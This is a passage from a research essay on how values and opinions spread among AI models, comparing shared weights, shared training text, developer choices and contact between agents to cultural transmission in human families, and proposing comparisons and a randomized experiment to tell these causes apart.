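Most surveys of language models' opinions cover a single point in time. Repeating them for every new release would help, but perhaps less than the simulation suggests. The simulated traits brought no advantage, and the researchers knew the leading variant at all times, whereas a company that releases two models a year provides only a few data points. Rapid change would also be weaker evidence against vertical transmission in AI, because a developer can retrain a whole line of models at once.

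### The same objection to human families

McElreath and Strimling (2008), in *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, similarly criticized research that infers vertical transmission from parent-child resemblance. They noted that shared genes could also explain the resemblance, as Tamariz and colleagues mention, and that the 1982 Stanford survey left out other adults. A child who learned from those adults would still resemble the parents if the adults and parents agreed.

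For example, people eagerly learn language from those outside the family, yet children usually speak as their parents do, and groups keep their languages for generations. A researcher who looked only at families could wrongly conclude that children learn language only from their parents.

The age at which researchers measure a trait can also mislead them. Robert Aunger's study of food taboos in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, which McElreath and Strimling cite, suggested that children first acquired taboos from their parents, but that adults later influenced one another enough to change the pattern. A survey of children would have missed the adults' influence on one another.

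AI systems have close equivalents of all three problems. A successor may share its predecessor's weights, which act somewhat like genes. Both models may have trained on the same web pages, which resemble the unmeasured adults. A test of a newly trained model will miss anything agents pick up from one another during use.

Family trees also can't explain why unrelated models agree, as the Chinese and American models did in Haslett and colleagues' survey. More surveys of the same kind would not show whether the agreement came from shared text, distillation or similar rules about harm.

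### Data that would separate the causes

The possible causes do predict different patterns when researchers can compare the right systems.

| Cause of a resemblance | Where it should appear |
|---|---|
| Shared weights | Among models with the same base, even when their developers and later training data differ |
| Shared text | Among models trained on the same text, even when their bases differ |
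| A developer's choices | Among one developer's models, including those with different bases |
| Contact between agents | In agents that met, but not in otherwise identical agents that did not |

The first two comparisons resemble adoption studies, in which researchers test whether children are more like their biological or adoptive parents. In a small example from Christian and colleagues, two reward models trained on the same preferences still differed according to their base model.

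The Hugging Face records could support the same comparison on a much larger scale. They often name a model's base, its developer and the data used to train it. Researchers could ask thousands of models the same questions about values and compare pairs that have only one of these in common. Researchers would still need to know whether a developer had trained on another model's answers, which a public record may not mention. Saved versions from each stage of training would show when a value first appeared.

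For agents, the most useful record would be the full context behind each post, including the operator's instructions and any saved notes. A platform such as Moltbook could also test a post's influence by showing it to a random half of its agents and hiding it from the rest. Researchers could then question both groups in new sessions, first with their notes and then without them. If the groups differed only when they had their notes, that would suggest the notes carried the post's influence. If the groups did not differ even with their notes, the post had at most a temporary effect on the measured value.
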